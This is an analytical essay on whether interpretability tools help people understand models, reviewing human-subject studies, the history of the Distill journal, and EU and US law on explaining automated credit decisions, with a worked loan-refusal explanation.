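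Most experiments test whether people can predict what a model will do, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing this. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the input, the output and the explanation, then predict what the model will do if the input changes. For example, halving applicant C's debt of £20,000 would raise C's probability of repayment only from 12% to 27%, and the lender would still refuse the loan. Someone who knows that the debt counted heavily against C might wrongly predict approval.

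A fair test also needs a baseline, since people can often guess a model's output without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore uses two phases to test whether people predict a language model's output better after seeing its own explanations.

Trust is different from all four abilities, because two people can accept a model's decisions equally often even if only one of them knows when to rely on it. Suppose the lender's model is right about 80 applicants in 100, and two officers each overrule it 20 times. The model was wrong in 15 of the cases the first officer overruled, so that officer gets 80 + 15 − 5 = 90 decisions right. It was wrong in only 4 of the cases the second officer overruled, so that officer gets 80 + 4 − 16 = 68 right.

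People can also feel that they understand a model when they don't. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people often felt they understood more than they could demonstrate. A questionnaire asking whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for a test of understanding.

### Research debt and the case for Distill

Distill's founding editors, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, set out their reasons for the journal in *Research Debt* (2017). They compare a field of research to a mountain that every newcomer has to climb. Good explanations would make the climb much easier, but researchers usually publish an idea in a rough state and move on. They call the accumulated shortfall research debt, by analogy with technical debt, which programmers build up when they write code quickly and leave the problems for later.

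Their argument depends on how the effort of communication, which they call interpretive labour, is shared. The explainer explains an idea once, while every reader has to work to understand it. According to Distill's guidance for authors, an outstanding article often took 100 hours or more to write and illustrate, and its articles had tens of thousands of readers. If an article took 100 hours to write and an editor spent another 50 on it, it would have to save each of 20,000 readers 27 seconds to save as much time as it took to produce. With 200 readers, it would have to save each of them 45 minutes.

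Readers benefit from a clear explanation, but the author and editor have to do the work of producing it. Olah and Carter thought that many researchers wanted to do this work and that the main obstacle was a lack of support. People who specialised in explanation had no career path, few places to learn and little recognition, because others did not regard their work as a real contribution to research.

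The journal was meant to provide that recognition. Its articles had the standard identifiers that let Google Scholar list them and let authors receive academic credit. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* also advertises $10,000 prizes for outstanding work in communicating and refining ideas.

The founders also wanted a different kind of article. In *Distill*, Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, announced its official launch that March. He described an ideal article as one that lets people change a model, test hypotheses and see the results immediately, and suggested that the word "readers" no longer described them adequately. The article on t-SNE came close to this ideal, since anyone could change the perplexity and watch the plot change. Another article let people enter their own examples into a handwriting model and see its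 activations.

Distill reviewed submissions through GitHub and made the reviews of published articles public. Readers could raise further objections after publication, and moderators could display serious ones in the margin if the author did not address them. Reviewers judged whether an article advanced the research community's discussion, communicated outstandingly well and was honest about its weaknesses. The criteria did not include testing whether readers had understood the article, so reviewers and editors relied on their own judgement of how well it communicated.

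### Why the journal stopped

In July 2021, the editors of Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. The journal has not resumed. They gave several connected reasons, starting with exhaustion. All the editors were volunteers with other jobs, and they had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping authors with diagrams, writing and structure. Several volunteers burned out. Reviews became slower and more like those of an ordinary journal, and the editors doubted that the results were worth the authors' time.

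Mentoring authors also conflicted with judging their work. An editor might support an author for months and then have to reject the article. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the authors offered co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward, but an editor who accepted could no longer have judged the article independently. The advice also often came too late, because an article's foundations were fixed by the time it was submitted. Distill had withdrawn its formal mentoring policy before the break.

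The editors also no longer believed the theory behind Distill's founding, that a journal would make institutions take unconventional articles seriously. They concluded that open-minded institutions valued good work wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not persuaded by a journal. They now thought people produced so few of these articles mainly because the work took a lot of effort and a rare combination of scientific and design skills, rather than because they lacked a journal.

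Critics had complained that the journal served to promote its own editors. ML Anthology's bibliography *Distill 2017* lists five articles for that year, three of which had Olah or Carter as an author. The editors replied that few people had the interest and skill to write such articles, so some overlap between authors and editors was unavoidable, and that they had sometimes invited authors to become editors afterwards. Editors could not handle their own submissions, and the rules provided for an outside researcher to do so instead. The editors had also declined to publish several of their own articles that they thought readers would value. They blamed the appearance of corruption on the journal's structure and considered the articles themselves a public good.

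This reasonably answers the charge of self-promotion, but the people who wrote many of the articles also set the standard for good explanation, and they had little outside evidence. They cited a large readership and favourable informal comments, which show only that people liked the articles. Borowski and colleagues later tested the method from *Feature Visualization* on other people and found that ordinary photographs helped participants more than the method did.

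Distill's editors recommended that most authors publish on their own websites, using its free template, or submit to venues such as VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI. Anthropic published its two papers on attribution graphs on such a site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) also discusses research debt and suggests new interfaces to make research easier to follow. Self-publication removes the conflict between mentoring authors and judging their work, but it doesn't provide the editor's 50 hours of help.

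### What readers learn from interactive articles

Distill published its own review of the evidence, *Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen et al., 2020). The review examined more than 60 interactive articles from journalism, research and education, and identified five ways the format might help: connecting people with data, making systems playful, prompting readers to reflect, personalising what they read and reducing mental effort.

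The review links these to research on learning. For instance, people tend to learn more when they explain material to themselves, and they tend to remember it better after a quiz. They also do better when information comes in segments and when words and pictures appear together.

This is good evidence for some of the techniques, but much weaker evidence for interactive articles as a whole. Hohman and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have measured whether such articles help people learn. Large publishers don't share their data, and laboratory results may not apply to people reading at home. In one of the few figures available, the *New York Times* reported that only a fraction of its readers interacted with anything on the page, which limits how much the interactive features could teach them.

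In an interview with Storybench, Hohman described the effect as a "moderate boost in information retention". Two of the review's four contributors founded a magazine for interactive articles, so they had an interest in the format, but they were open about the gaps in the evidence. In the doctoral thesis *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, Conlen also notes the lack of evidence on how people use these articles in real life.

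Readers who remembered more of an article would not necessarily understand a model better. Someone might remember that t-SNE plots distort distances and still misread the next one. A more relevant experiment would give one group the interactive article on t-SNE and another group the same text with fixed pictures, then ask both to interpret new plots. Jeon and colleagues found that misreadings were still common years after that article appeared, but many of the people who misuse t-SNE may never have read it, so this doesn't show that its readers learned nothing.

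### Clear models and missed mistakes

The most thorough experiments on readable models are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recorded their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,800 members of the public for four experiments. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with the help of a simple linear model.

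The researchers gave some participants a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and gave others one that used eight variables. In each group, half could see how much each variable added to the price, while the rest saw only the prediction. For nearly every apartment, all the participants saw the same prediction, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the model was presented.

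For each test apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the workings of the two-variable model were the best at predicting it, as the researchers had expected. But those who saw the workings of the eight-variable model were worse at this than people who saw no workings.

Being able to predict the model's output did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants' own estimates were less accurate than the model's. Those with the clear two-variable model followed it no more closely than those with the hidden eight-variable model. The group with the clear model reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

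The researchers also included apartments that the model would overprice. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the model's workings had the information to spot this mistake, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants who saw only the prediction.

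| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Correction of the overpriced three-bathroom apartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Worse with clear models |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical US levels | Worse with clear models |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants first gave their own estimate without seeing a model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants received a warning about the unusual layout | Worse with clear models without the warning; no significant difference with it |

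The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction after making an estimate of their own:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first said $800,000, saw a prediction of $1.2 million and settled on $1 million would have a weight of 0.5. By this measure, the clear two-variable model had no more influence than the hidden eight-variable one. Describing the hidden model as a human expert made no significant difference either.

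Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed mistakes. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd layout, and people who had correctly guessed the model's inflated prediction may have stuck too closely to that figure. The second explanation can't account for the fourth experiment, in which participants did not have to guess the prediction, so distraction probably contributed. The warning removed the measurable disadvantage of clear models, but it also told people where to look, so it doesn't show that they could have found the mistake by themselves.

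These results don't refute Rudin's case for interpretable models. The researchers point out that they designed the unusual apartments by looking at the model's workings and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. Seeing those workings helped experts find the model's weaknesses, even though the same information hindered people pricing one apartment after another. A lender could publish its formula for auditors but might still need to give its loan officers a simpler display with warnings about unusual applicants.

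### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists' training in machine learning prevented such mistakes when they used two popular tools. One was SHAP, and the other displayed a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the results, so people can plot and inspect the whole model.

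The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then recruited eleven others at a large technology company and gave each of them a model, one of the two tools and census data containing the kinds of problems the interviews had revealed. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which created a suspicious spike in the model's predictions.

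Only four of the eleven participants questioned the spike at 38. One noticed that the data used three names for federal employees, though ten recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work well today. On average, they identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

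A survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning tested how closely they examined the plots. About half saw the real plots, and the others saw versions in which the researchers had rearranged the variables' names so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. People who saw the false plots were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were no more likely than the others to mention suspicions about the model or the tool, and they rated the model about as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

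The researchers gave participants a tutorial that explained the scores, but only 5.6% accurately described the score on the plots for single predictions, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of plot. About half did not understand the scores at all, often mistaking them for the model's predictions or the correct answers.

Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. These findings come from an exploratory analysis, and the relationships with confidence were weak, with a correlation of −0.27 between experience and confidence in the model. People using the GAM read their plots more accurately than people using SHAP, but the two tools explained different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

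The study is strong evidence that data scientists can misread these tools and trust them too much. No group searched for the same problems without a tool, so the study is not evidence that the tools made data scientists worse at their jobs. The survey also used fixed images, so participants could not run their own checks on a strange result.

Kaur and colleagues recommend more interactive tools that let users ask follow-up questions. The designers of Microsoft's interactive system *Gamut* used it to study how professional data scientists interpret models. Some participants asked to use it in their own work, and Kaur's participants liked their plots too, but wanting or liking a tool doesn't show that it helps people understand a model better.

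### How faithful an explanation has to be

Researchers usually try to improve explanations by making them more faithful to the model, assuming people will then understand the model better. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption with 200 university graduates in the UK and the US.

Each participant saw a series of wavy lines and had to predict whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers had added a peak to every line in class A and a dip to every line in class B, but random ups and downs of about the same size made these hard to find. A coloured overlay, like a saliency map, marked the part of the line that supposedly determined the AI's decision. It did not show whether that part was a peak or a dip, so participants still had to work out the rule.

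For one group, the coloured region matched the true location. For the others, the researchers moved it so that it overlapped the true location by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then made 20 predictions without it, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap with the true location | Average correct predictions | People who could name the peaks or dips |
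|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell significantly when the overlay's faithfulness dropped from 85% to 70%, but hardly at all from 70% to 55%, perhaps because people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, as the data are compatible with either a loss of almost 15 percentage points at 85% or a small gain.

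With perfect overlays, some participants predicted very well while others remained close to chance, a split the averages don't show. Nobody scored above 75% when the overlap was 70% or less. Less faithful explanations therefore seem to have prevented some people from discovering the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Most people could not name the pattern even when the explanation was perfectly faithful. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern. They may have learned to recognise the peaks without being able to describe them, but an auditor who has to write down what a model does would need to do both. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the overlay was perfect. This is a serious problem for user satisfaction surveys, because outside an experiment nobody can be sure that an explanation is perfect.

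The design gave the researchers unusually good control, but it involved no real model, and the lines had no meaning that participants could use. In many real tasks, people have background knowledge that helps them notice a bad explanation or manage without a good one. Baer and colleagues suggest this is one reason earlier studies with photographs found no clear link between the faithfulness of saliency maps and people's performance. Another possible reason is that those studies compared maps that also differed in appearance and complexity.

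### Language models in place of participants

Experiments like these are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with another model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first model's outputs, and estimates how useful explanations would be to people by how much they improve those predictions. It justifies this by citing earlier research that found a positive correlation between such scores and human judgements of usefulness.

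*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict another model's output without using the explanation being tested. For example, if the task is to predict whether a model will classify a film review as positive, a capable language model can work out the answer from the review itself, so a useless explanation would appear to work. Comparing the language model's predictions with and without the explanation would expose this, but if it was nearly always right without the explanation, even a good one would have little room to improve its score.

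The language model might also easily use an explanation that would overwhelm a person, such as a list of 50 attributions. Eight visible coefficients seem to have overwhelmed many people pricing apartments. Automatic tests could help researchers discard explanations that contain no useful information, but they can't show that a particular group of people will understand the rest.

Results from human tests also vary by task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites earlier work by Limpijankit and colleagues, who found that explanations helped people predict language models' behaviour more on tasks that required skill than on those that required knowledge. A good result on one task therefore doesn't show that an explanation will help with every use of a model.

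### Whether the results apply to experts and large models

No participants in these three studies inspected a large language model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that their results come from one kind of model in one domain, and that data scientists or experts in other fields might behave differently.

Experts who inspect large models have more time than the participants in the experiments did. Half of Baer's participants finished within about 12 minutes, while Lindsey and colleagues allow one or two hours to understand a single attribution graph. Experts can also test an interpretation by suppressing a feature and running the model again, whereas the participants had to rely on what they saw. And experts usually look for faults deliberately, as the researchers did when they noticed the price of an extra bathroom.

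On the other hand, Kaur's participants accepted doubtful plots despite their expertise in machine learning, and experts did no better than lay people when Borowski and colleagues tested feature visualisations. Visualisations of large models also show much more information. If eight coefficients are too many for people to use well, a pruned attribution graph with 55 nodes could be worse, especially when its features have persuasive but inaccurate labels.

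Direct evidence about experts is scarce. *DECODE* (2026), a tool for finding out why automatic interpretations of a model fail, reports successful case studies with three domain experts. Three experts are enough to show that some people can use the tool, but too few to measure how often it would mislead them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) aims to automate the labelling of features, which currently takes people a lot of work. Automation would save time but remove a stage at which a researcher might notice that a feature doesn't fit its label.

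The percentages from the apartment and wavy-line experiments probably don't apply to experts, but people at any level of skill could plausibly make the same errors. Developers of inspection tools should therefore have to show that experts using the tools avoid these errors. One way would be to plant a known fault in a large model and randomly assign experts to look for it with either the new tool or ordinary testing. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group found the fault, how long they took, and how many confidently reported a fault that wasn't there.

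## What an affected person is owed, and whether these tools supply it

Developers can inspect their own models as much as they like, but an affected person usually sees only what the law makes a company disclose. In the European Union, most of these duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The leading ruling on explanations is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began with a phone contract costing €10 a month. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union, which tells national courts how to interpret EU law.)

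### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer whom the judgment calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about how it had assessed her. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her.

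The company had told CK very little. It had sent her a score and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. The company gave CK nothing more, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the law required. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK first won.

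The Vienna court had also appointed an expert to determine what information CK should receive. This included the personal data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply scores from the six months before and after CK's own, so that she could check that it had calculated them all by the same rule.

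### The procedure "actually applied"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

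In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the CJEU had already interpreted Article 22 broadly. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) explains that a score from an outside agency can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Without this reading, the phone operator could have said that the agency produced the score, and the agency could have said that the operator made the decision.

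Legal scholars disagreed about whether these articles created a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions one explicitly only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) does create such a right, mainly because people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding what led to it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the specific result.

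The word "actually" comes close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. "Equal weighting" sounded plausible, but it evidently didn't describe how CK came to be refused. The Court said that if the Vienna court confirmed that the two results differed, the company would have to explain how it had reached the one behind the refusal.

The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand. Under the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The expert's list would therefore probably have failed on its own, even though someone with the right skills could have used it to recalculate the score. But a company can't avoid explaining a decision by saying that its model is too complicated.

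These requirements are hard to meet together for a complex model, because a complete account will be too long and a short one has to leave something out. The Court doesn't specify how much a company may omit. For profiling like CK's, it says the national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court doesn't call it that or require it.

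Simple models avoid most of the problem. The table of four scores that decided applicant F's case is both complete and concise, which is another argument for Rudin's interpretable models.

### Who checks the explanation

The Vienna court was also worried that companies could give false explanations, and asked whether people must be able to check them. The CJEU replied that people can check their personal data under another part of Article 15, but it didn't require companies to give people the means to test the explanation itself.

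Authorities and courts do much of the checking. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that such a general exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person should see.

This is a sensible compromise, since an authority can hire an expert to compare the explanation with the model. But it helps only people whose disputes reach an authority, and CK's case shows how long that can take. Someone given a plausible but false explanation may never realise there is anything to dispute.

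### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on how to explain automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, organisations would have to provide two kinds of explanation:

| | General explanation | Specific explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When | Always, usually before the decision | On request |
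| Personal data | All the categories that the process may use | The person's own data that affected the decision |
| Factor weights | The overall weight of each factor | The weight of each factor in this decision |
| Procedure | How decisions work in general | The steps taken, including any intermediate scores |

General weights can be a poor guide to a single decision. In Górski's example, income has half the total weight in a model, but credit history may decide a particular case. Before *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an Amsterdam appeal court had required companies to disclose only the overall weights. The CJEU's references to a specific result seem to favour the Dutch authority's stricter view.

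The authority recommends presenting explanations in layers. The first would state the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the most relevant data. The person could then click through to a fuller account of how the algorithm produced the result. This is a reasonable way to balance completeness and brevity, provided the first layer isn't misleading by itself.

Under the draft, explanations should also use plain and definite language. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports one of the draft's examples, in which a lender tells an applicant that they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the better version, the lender tells the applicant that it rejected the application and that the amount requested had the greatest influence.

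The improved sentence is clearer, but it omits the comparison, and applicant F's case showed that the answer can depend on it. It also leaves out whether the lender would have approved a smaller loan. A lender that reports factor weights should state the comparison and add at least one change that would have led to approval.

For more complex models, the draft discusses factor weights, which tools such as SHAP and LIME can calculate, and counterfactuals. It warns that no available technique explains a decision fully enough on its own, so organisations may have to add other information.

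PPC Land also describes a Finnish case from the draft that shows how useful a counterfactual can be. An automated system rejected a man's loan application, and when he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could hardly change either, but the explanation gave him a strong reason to object. Lenders often prefer to report changes that applicants can make, such as paying off debt, but reporting only those will hide this kind of discrimination.

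The authority is strictest about opaque models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026), the draft counts large neural networks among these and says that nobody can currently explain such models well enough to satisfy the right to explanation. Before deploying one, an organisation would have to work out whether it could meet its duties. Asking a language model to explain its own answer would not count as an explanation, because the model can't evaluate its own weights or training.

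The limited success of attribution graphs gives some support to this position, but the category is rather broad. A small neural network that uses a few columns of financial data, like the lender's, can give exact counterfactuals even if nobody can easily read its weights.

The consultation on the draft closed on 26 May 2026. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, which describes a workshop that month, said the authority would publish the guidance later in the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early October, so companies can't yet rely on the details.

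Better explanations will also do little for people who don't know they can ask for them. PPC Land reports a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five didn't know about their right to human intervention. In October 2026, the news agency ANP's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* reported that the authority had examined a sample of debt collection agencies and thought some might well be making unlawful, fully automated decisions without realising it.

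### Which rules cover a loan

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated.

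In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and it is debatable whether this also affects Article 86. The article is outside the chapter containing those duties, so delaying that chapter alone would not directly delay the article. But the chapter also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and if those rules don't yet apply, Article 86 may have no decisions to cover.

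For loans, the question may not matter much. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and Górski argues that the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive provides it for credit scoring. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the logic and risks of that processing, and of its significance and effects on the decision.

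The directive also requires lenders to assess people using only relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. An explanation that lists the data used can therefore reveal a breach even if it gives little detail about the calculation.

The new right may be much like the old one. According to a document on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's site for official publications, the proposed Dutch rule differs somewhat in wording from the GDPR's provisions but is materially the same.

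In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons, or tell applicants that they can ask for them, whether or not it used a model. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. A lender might tell C that the reasons were high debt relative to income and a missed payment. Both would be true, but C still wouldn't know that the lender would have refused even without the missed payment.

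From 1 January 2027, California's new privacy rules will let people ask about the logic of some automated decisions. A Colorado law on automated decisions is due to take effect on the same day.

### Whether a plot could be enough

None of these rules says which tools a company should use. A lender might therefore offer C a plot from something like the Embedding Projector, with C's point among those of other applicants. The argument that this would not be enough has three premises:

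1. The affected person must be able to contest the result.
2. To contest it, they need to know how their data led to the result.
3. A plot of representations shows where their case lies, but not how their data produced the result.

The first premise has good legal support where Article 22 applies, because the CJEU treats the ability to contest a decision as the main purpose of the explanation. The premise is weaker elsewhere. For example, a plot might satisfy a law that required only notice of an automated decision.

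The second premise is too strong. Without knowing anything about the model, C could ask a member of staff to review the case, or ask for a copy of the data and find that the missed payment belongs to someone else. But C would need to know the link to judge whether that error mattered, or to argue that the model gives debt too much weight. So the premise should say that people need the link to contest a decision effectively, which is also how the CJEU reasons.

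The lender's model supports the third premise. C has an income of £20,000, debt of £20,000 and one missed payment. Suppose applicant G has the same income but £10,000 of debt and three missed payments. Both have the same activations, 0 for unit 1 and 2.00 for unit 2, so any plot of that layer would put them in the same place.

| | C | G |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (0.00, 2.00) | (0.00, 2.00) |
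| Probability of repayment | 12% | 12% |
| Probability if all missed payments were errors | 18% | 52% |

The lender would still refuse both after correcting the record, because it requires more than 60%, but only G would be close to approval. They could not learn this from their shared position on the plot, even if the projection were perfect and the lender coloured every point by its outcome.

Lawyers often treat similar cases as reasons in themselves, and C could reasonably complain if the lender had approved someone with the same finances. But a fixed model with no random element always gives identical applicants the same score, so C won't find such a case unless the lender changed the model or a member of staff overruled it. C's neighbours on the plot will mostly be other refused applicants, which shows that the model was consistent but not that it was right to refuse them.

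A better use of similar cases is to find the approved applicants whose original data are most like C's and show how they differ from C, as the What-If Tool does. Each counterfactual is based on a real person, whose privacy the lender would have to protect. This method also provides some of the missing link, but it does so by comparing input variables and running the model, without using the plot.

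The one exception is a model that finds the ten most similar past applicants and approves a new applicant if most of them repaid. If the lender used such a model, those ten cases would be part of the procedure "actually applied", and a list of them would explain a good deal. C would still need to know how the lender measured similarity. The lender's neural network doesn't work like this, so its neighbour lists can't explain its decisions in the same way.

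Another objection is that the GDPR itself recommends visualisation, but it does so as a way to present information, in addition to words. Recital 58 says that information for the public or for affected people should be concise, accessible and in plain language, and that organisations should "additionally, where appropriate" use visualisation. This supports a chart of how C's chances change with debt, for example, but it doesn't make a picture of something else an explanation.

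With the second premise amended, the argument succeeds for models like the lender's, though it doesn't apply to every visualisation. Plots can still help developers treat people fairly. A developer might use one to find a group of wrongly labelled applicants and retrain the model, which could help C more than any letter.

### An explanation for C

If C had applied in an EU country, the lender could meet most of these requirements in one short message:

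> We refused your application automatically. The main reason was your debt of £20,000, which is high for an income of £20,000. One missed payment also counted against you. We would have approved the loan if your debt had been £1,000, or if your income had been about £56,000. If the missed payment is an error, please tell us. Correcting it would not be enough by itself, but we could then approve you with a debt of £8,000. You can contest this decision, tell us your view and ask a member of staff to review it.

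Removing the missed payment raises C's probability of repayment by only six percentage points, so a list of separate effects would make it seem hardly worth correcting. But removing it also greatly reduces the debt C would have to pay off, which a lender would find only by changing two input variables together.

All these figures come from running the model on altered inputs, which the Embedding Projector can't do. Of the tools considered so far, only counterfactuals and attributions answer C's question directly, and attributions need a stated baseline.

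The message still doesn't show that the lender has described its model honestly, and C can't check that without help. It also doesn't justify the lender's rules.

### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to measure which explanation methods best fit the AI Act. They chose ten widely used methods that work with any model and scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as stability. They then decided which properties each part of the Act requires.

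For Article 86, they concluded that an explanation should include only factors that affected the output and miss none that did. It should also remain stable when the input changes slightly, be short, and to some extent resist manipulation. Each property has a legal weight λ, which is 1 if it is mandatory and 0.5 if the law requires it only partly. The properties fall into three groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and the score for each group is

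group score = (sum of λ × property score) / (sum of λ)

where the property scores are first divided by 5. The overall score is the average of the three groups. SHAP, for example, received 4 for both stability and resistance to manipulation, so its robustness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.80. The table compares it with three other methods, including DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals:

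| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues make their assumptions unusually easy to inspect, and their mapping from legal text to technical properties is useful, but the numbers look more precise than they are. ChatGPT produced the first set of property scores, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature, so the final scores are their own judgements. They say the scores make sense only as comparisons between these ten methods and don't prove that any method complies with the law.

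The researchers gave DiCE 1 out of 5 for stability because repeated runs can give different counterfactuals. That one judgement put DiCE behind SHAP. If they had given it 4, as they gave SHAP, its overall score would have risen from 0.67 to 0.80 and the two would have tied. The low mark is fair for random searches, but a lender whose model has three input variables can check all the sensible changes systematically and get the same answer every time.

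SHAP's score of 4 for resistance to manipulation also seems generous, since Slack and colleagues hid models' discrimination from it. Reducing that score to 1 would lower SHAP's total only to 0.73, so it would still rank first. The researchers found that varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the rankings. They did not vary the property scores in the same way, although these are probably less certain than the weights.

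None of the seven properties measures whether a person could use the explanation to contest a decision. Applicant F's Shapley values were faithful, stable and short, but they didn't show that correcting the income alone wouldn't reverse the refusal. The framework doesn't require explanations under Article 86 to be complete, so it wouldn't penalise this omission.

Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP for the analysis and adding counterfactuals or rules to make the result easier to understand. This suggestion is more convincing than the ranking. They also propose having legal and technical experts test the scores on real systems. Such a test should also include refused applicants.

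### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks the search for a better technical explanation is largely a mistake. Philosophers of science distinguish between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge might reach a decision partly through intuition or mood, but has to give reasons based on facts and law, and nobody expects a description of the judge's brain activity. Górski argues that methods such as SHAP and LIME offer something like that description, when consumers need reasons they can examine and challenge.

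On this view, a lender should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, then show how they lead to the refusal. It can't just report that the model gave a low score. Similarly, a judge who relies on an expert witness still has to explain the decision, and can't just say that the expert decided the case.

Górski supports this with studies, including his own, in which lawyers struggled to understand technical explanations. Some saw passages of text with the most influential words highlighted, which was nothing like the arguments and evidence they normally worked with. He also says that banks use such methods mainly to improve their models. If companies then pass the output on to customers, they may formally comply with the law without telling anyone anything useful, which he calls a regulatory fiction.

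The argument is right that C's message links the data to the result but doesn't justify the lender's rules. To justify them, the lender would have to explain why missed payments matter and why the threshold is 60%, and C could challenge those reasons even if every figure was correct. Under European guidelines on automated decisions, companies should already explain why the data they use are relevant, which is part of such a justification.

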